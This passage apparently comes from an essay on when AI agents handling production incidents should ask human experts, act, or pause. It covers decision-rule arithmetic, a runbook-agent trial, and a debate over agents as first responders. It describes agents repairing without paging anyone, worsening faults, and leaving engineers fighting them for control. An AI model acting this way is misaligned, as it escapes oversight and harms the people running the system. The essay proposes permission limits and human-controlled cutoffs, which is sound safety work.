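An answer that stays in a chat window helps only once. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tested an agent that proposes corrections to the runbook. They posted the paper publicly in November 2026, but it describes an older system that used Claude Sonnet 3.7. During the 17-week trial at Amazon Web Services, eight engineers took turns looking after a data-reporting service and handled 232 incident tickets.

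For the first eight weeks, the agent read each new ticket, consulted the runbook and the logs, and posted its advice, typically within 36 seconds. For the next nine weeks, it also reviewed each ticket after the engineers closed it. It compared its advice with what they had done, treated the difference as a possible gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit, which an engineer had to approve.

That approval was necessary. In one case, a reviewer rejected an edit because it suggested checking a log file that did not exist in that system. The agent had generalised from another service's runbook. The agent also helped little with new kinds of fault. When a rogue internal library caused an incident, the agent retrieved a loosely related page. An engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing page.

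D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents took less time to resolve, but their weekly figures do not show this clearly. The average resolution time for automatic alarms fell below one day in week six of the second phase, then rose above eight days in week seven. They also had no comparison group.

More surprisingly, engineers made fewer runbook edits per ticket after the agent began suggesting them, 0.14 compared with 0.36 before. These rates are based on the paper's weekly tables, which show 28 edits in the first phase and 21 in the second, although its text gives 28 for the whole trial. Tickets doubled in the second phase, which left less time for writing, so the suggestions may not have caused the fall. But they evidently did not remove the main obstacle, which was finding time to review and approve edits. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that agents cannot replace a policy that requires or rewards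 updates.

The runbook grew by a third, to about 82,000 words, and the agent had no way to remove outdated advice. Each recorded answer should therefore include what would make it obsolete. For Marta's rule, that might be a change in the supplier's delivery time or in how the restart works. D'Antonio and Xie also recommend keeping the agent from reading its own earlier feedback, because doing so can reinforce its mistakes.

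A method like this recovers only what engineers write in their tickets, and Marta's ticket would probably mention only the restart.

### When nobody knows the answer

For Knight Capital's eighth server, q was probably zero, since nobody at the firm seems to have known what was on it. Under the rule, asking about the constraint is then worth nothing, however large the loss. The agent should still compare the expected loss from acting, p × L, with the benefit before it goes ahead. In the payment example, the expected loss is $10,000, so if deleting the setting would save $500 a year in upkeep, the agent should leave it in place.

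If the change is necessary, a test can take the place of asking someone. Suppose the change has a 0.5% chance of causing a $2 million loss, and a trial on a copy of the payment system costs $1,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing the problem if there is one. The trial is worth 0.005 × 0.3 × $2 million = $3,000, so the company should run it. It can then make the change at a quiet hour, on a small part of the system, with someone watching.

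A person who does not know about the constraint may still know how much an outage would cost or whether the job can wait until Sunday, and somebody has to accept the risk on the company's behalf. The agent should therefore report that nobody knows, and not treat "I don't know" as permission. If three people who ought to understand a component cannot explain it, that is a reason to raise the estimate of p.

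### When waiting does harm

When a system is already failing, every minute without a repair can cost money or endanger people. The rule includes the harm from this delay in c. If an outage costs the payment company $30,000 an hour and the engineer takes 20 minutes to reply, waiting costs $10,000. That is more than the $6,000 the question is worth, so the agent should try the repair.

Often the agent can also put the system into a safe state and then ask. The New York Stock Exchange did this when it halted trading in 2015, and the operators at Texas City could have done it by stopping the feed. If the payment company can switch to a backup for those 20 minutes at a cost of $3,000, c falls to $3,300, and the agent should switch over and ask.

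People should choose and rehearse an agent's holding actions in advance, because a pause improvised during an emergency can violate an unknown constraint, just as an improvised repair can. Shutting off a pump, for example, may stop the cooling of equipment three buildings away.

Lin and colleagues note that deferring to an expert is most valuable before an irreversible step, because the expert has fewer options afterwards. An agent that expects to need help should ask while it is still investigating, not after it has run out of ideas.

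### When there are too many questions

The people most worth asking have the least time. Bakal uses the term "institutional knowledge tax" for the time senior engineers spend supplying context that agents and newcomers cannot work out for themselves. If ten agents each ask Marta three questions a day and each answer takes ten minutes, she spends five hours a day answering.

A queue makes every further question more expensive. In Saketos and colleagues' model, if experts finish at most one question an hour, and do so with probability μ, the expected cost of clearing a queue of b questions is

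h × b × (b + 1) ÷ (2μ)

where h is what it costs to leave one question unanswered for an hour. Suppose h is $100 and Marta has a 50% chance of finishing a question in any hour. The first question in an empty queue adds $200, and the tenth adds $2,000. A question worth $1,000 is therefore worth asking on a quiet morning but not when nine others are waiting. In experiments with maths and medical questions, taking the queue into account made little difference when experts kept up and a great deal when they fell behind.

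Raising the threshold for asking during busy periods makes the agent take more risks. That is reasonable for small risks, but a company should still require the agent to ask about irreversible actions when the queue is long. It can put those questions first and leave low-stakes ones for a daily batch.

Written answers reduce the number of questions if agents find and use them. Yahoo gave its agents 87 packages of instructions about its own practices, and 67 engineers who answered a survey reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. These figures are the engineers' own estimates, and Bakal designed the system. If the work of answering questions falls mostly on senior staff, they should have saved the most time. The survey detected no significant difference by length of service, but it could have missed one with so few respondents.

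The agent could also send routine questions to a junior engineer, who asks Marta only when stuck. Answers take longer and some will be wrong, but the junior engineer learns the exceptions, and after a year the company has two people who can answer the agent's questions.

### Agents as first responders

In August 2026, two engineers disagreed publicly about how much of this work agents should do before waking anyone. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first to every alert and have a tool for paging a person. Companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore many small signs of trouble. An agent could investigate all of them, close the false alarms, fix what it can and page someone only for a "genuinely novel" problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

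Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects some teams to adopt the plan and agents to fix many incidents. The danger is a complicated incident in which the agents don't page anyone, attempt a repair, make the fault worse, and try again. When people do get involved, they have to understand the original problem, everything the agents changed, and agents that may still be changing things. Hochstein imagines engineers fighting the agents for control of the system.

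Tane makes a good case about attention, since an agent that read every message would at least have opened the 97 emails that Knight's staff ignored. His proposal is more cautious than its slogan. He wants most investigations to end in a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer accepts or rejects, and he advises teams to start with one noisy alert and an agent with read-only access.

He also suggests comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. That would expose a poor agent but would reveal little about how an agent handles rare constraints. If such a constraint matters in one of every 200 alerts, a trial with 30 alerts has only a 14% chance of including at least one such case. Choosing an alert that everyone already dismisses makes the trial even easier to pass.

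The weakest part of Tane's plan is that the agent pages a person only when it recognises something new. A crashed invoice job with a runbook entry is about as routine as an alert can be, so the agent would fix it without paging anyone, and customers would discover the error. A pull request would help only if its reviewer knew Marta's rule.

Hochstein's fear is plausible, and agents have already made running systems worse in experiments. In an earlier post, summarised by daily.dev, Hochstein argued that a single agent tends to fixate on one explanation, so responders need to tell each other what they believe and what they have changed. An agent working alone at night has no other responder to keep it informed.

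The two positions are easier to combine than the titles suggest. Agents could respond first to every alert, with permission to read everything but to make only the reversible repairs that people have approved for that system. A named person would have to agree to any other action. InfoQ (2026) recommends regular incident exercises to keep responders' skills from fading, and these could include switching off an agent in the middle of a repair.

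The most important limit would apply after a repair fails. Software outside the agent would withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and page an engineer with a list of what the agent had done. Because the agent could not attempt another repair, the engineer would have only one failed repair to understand.
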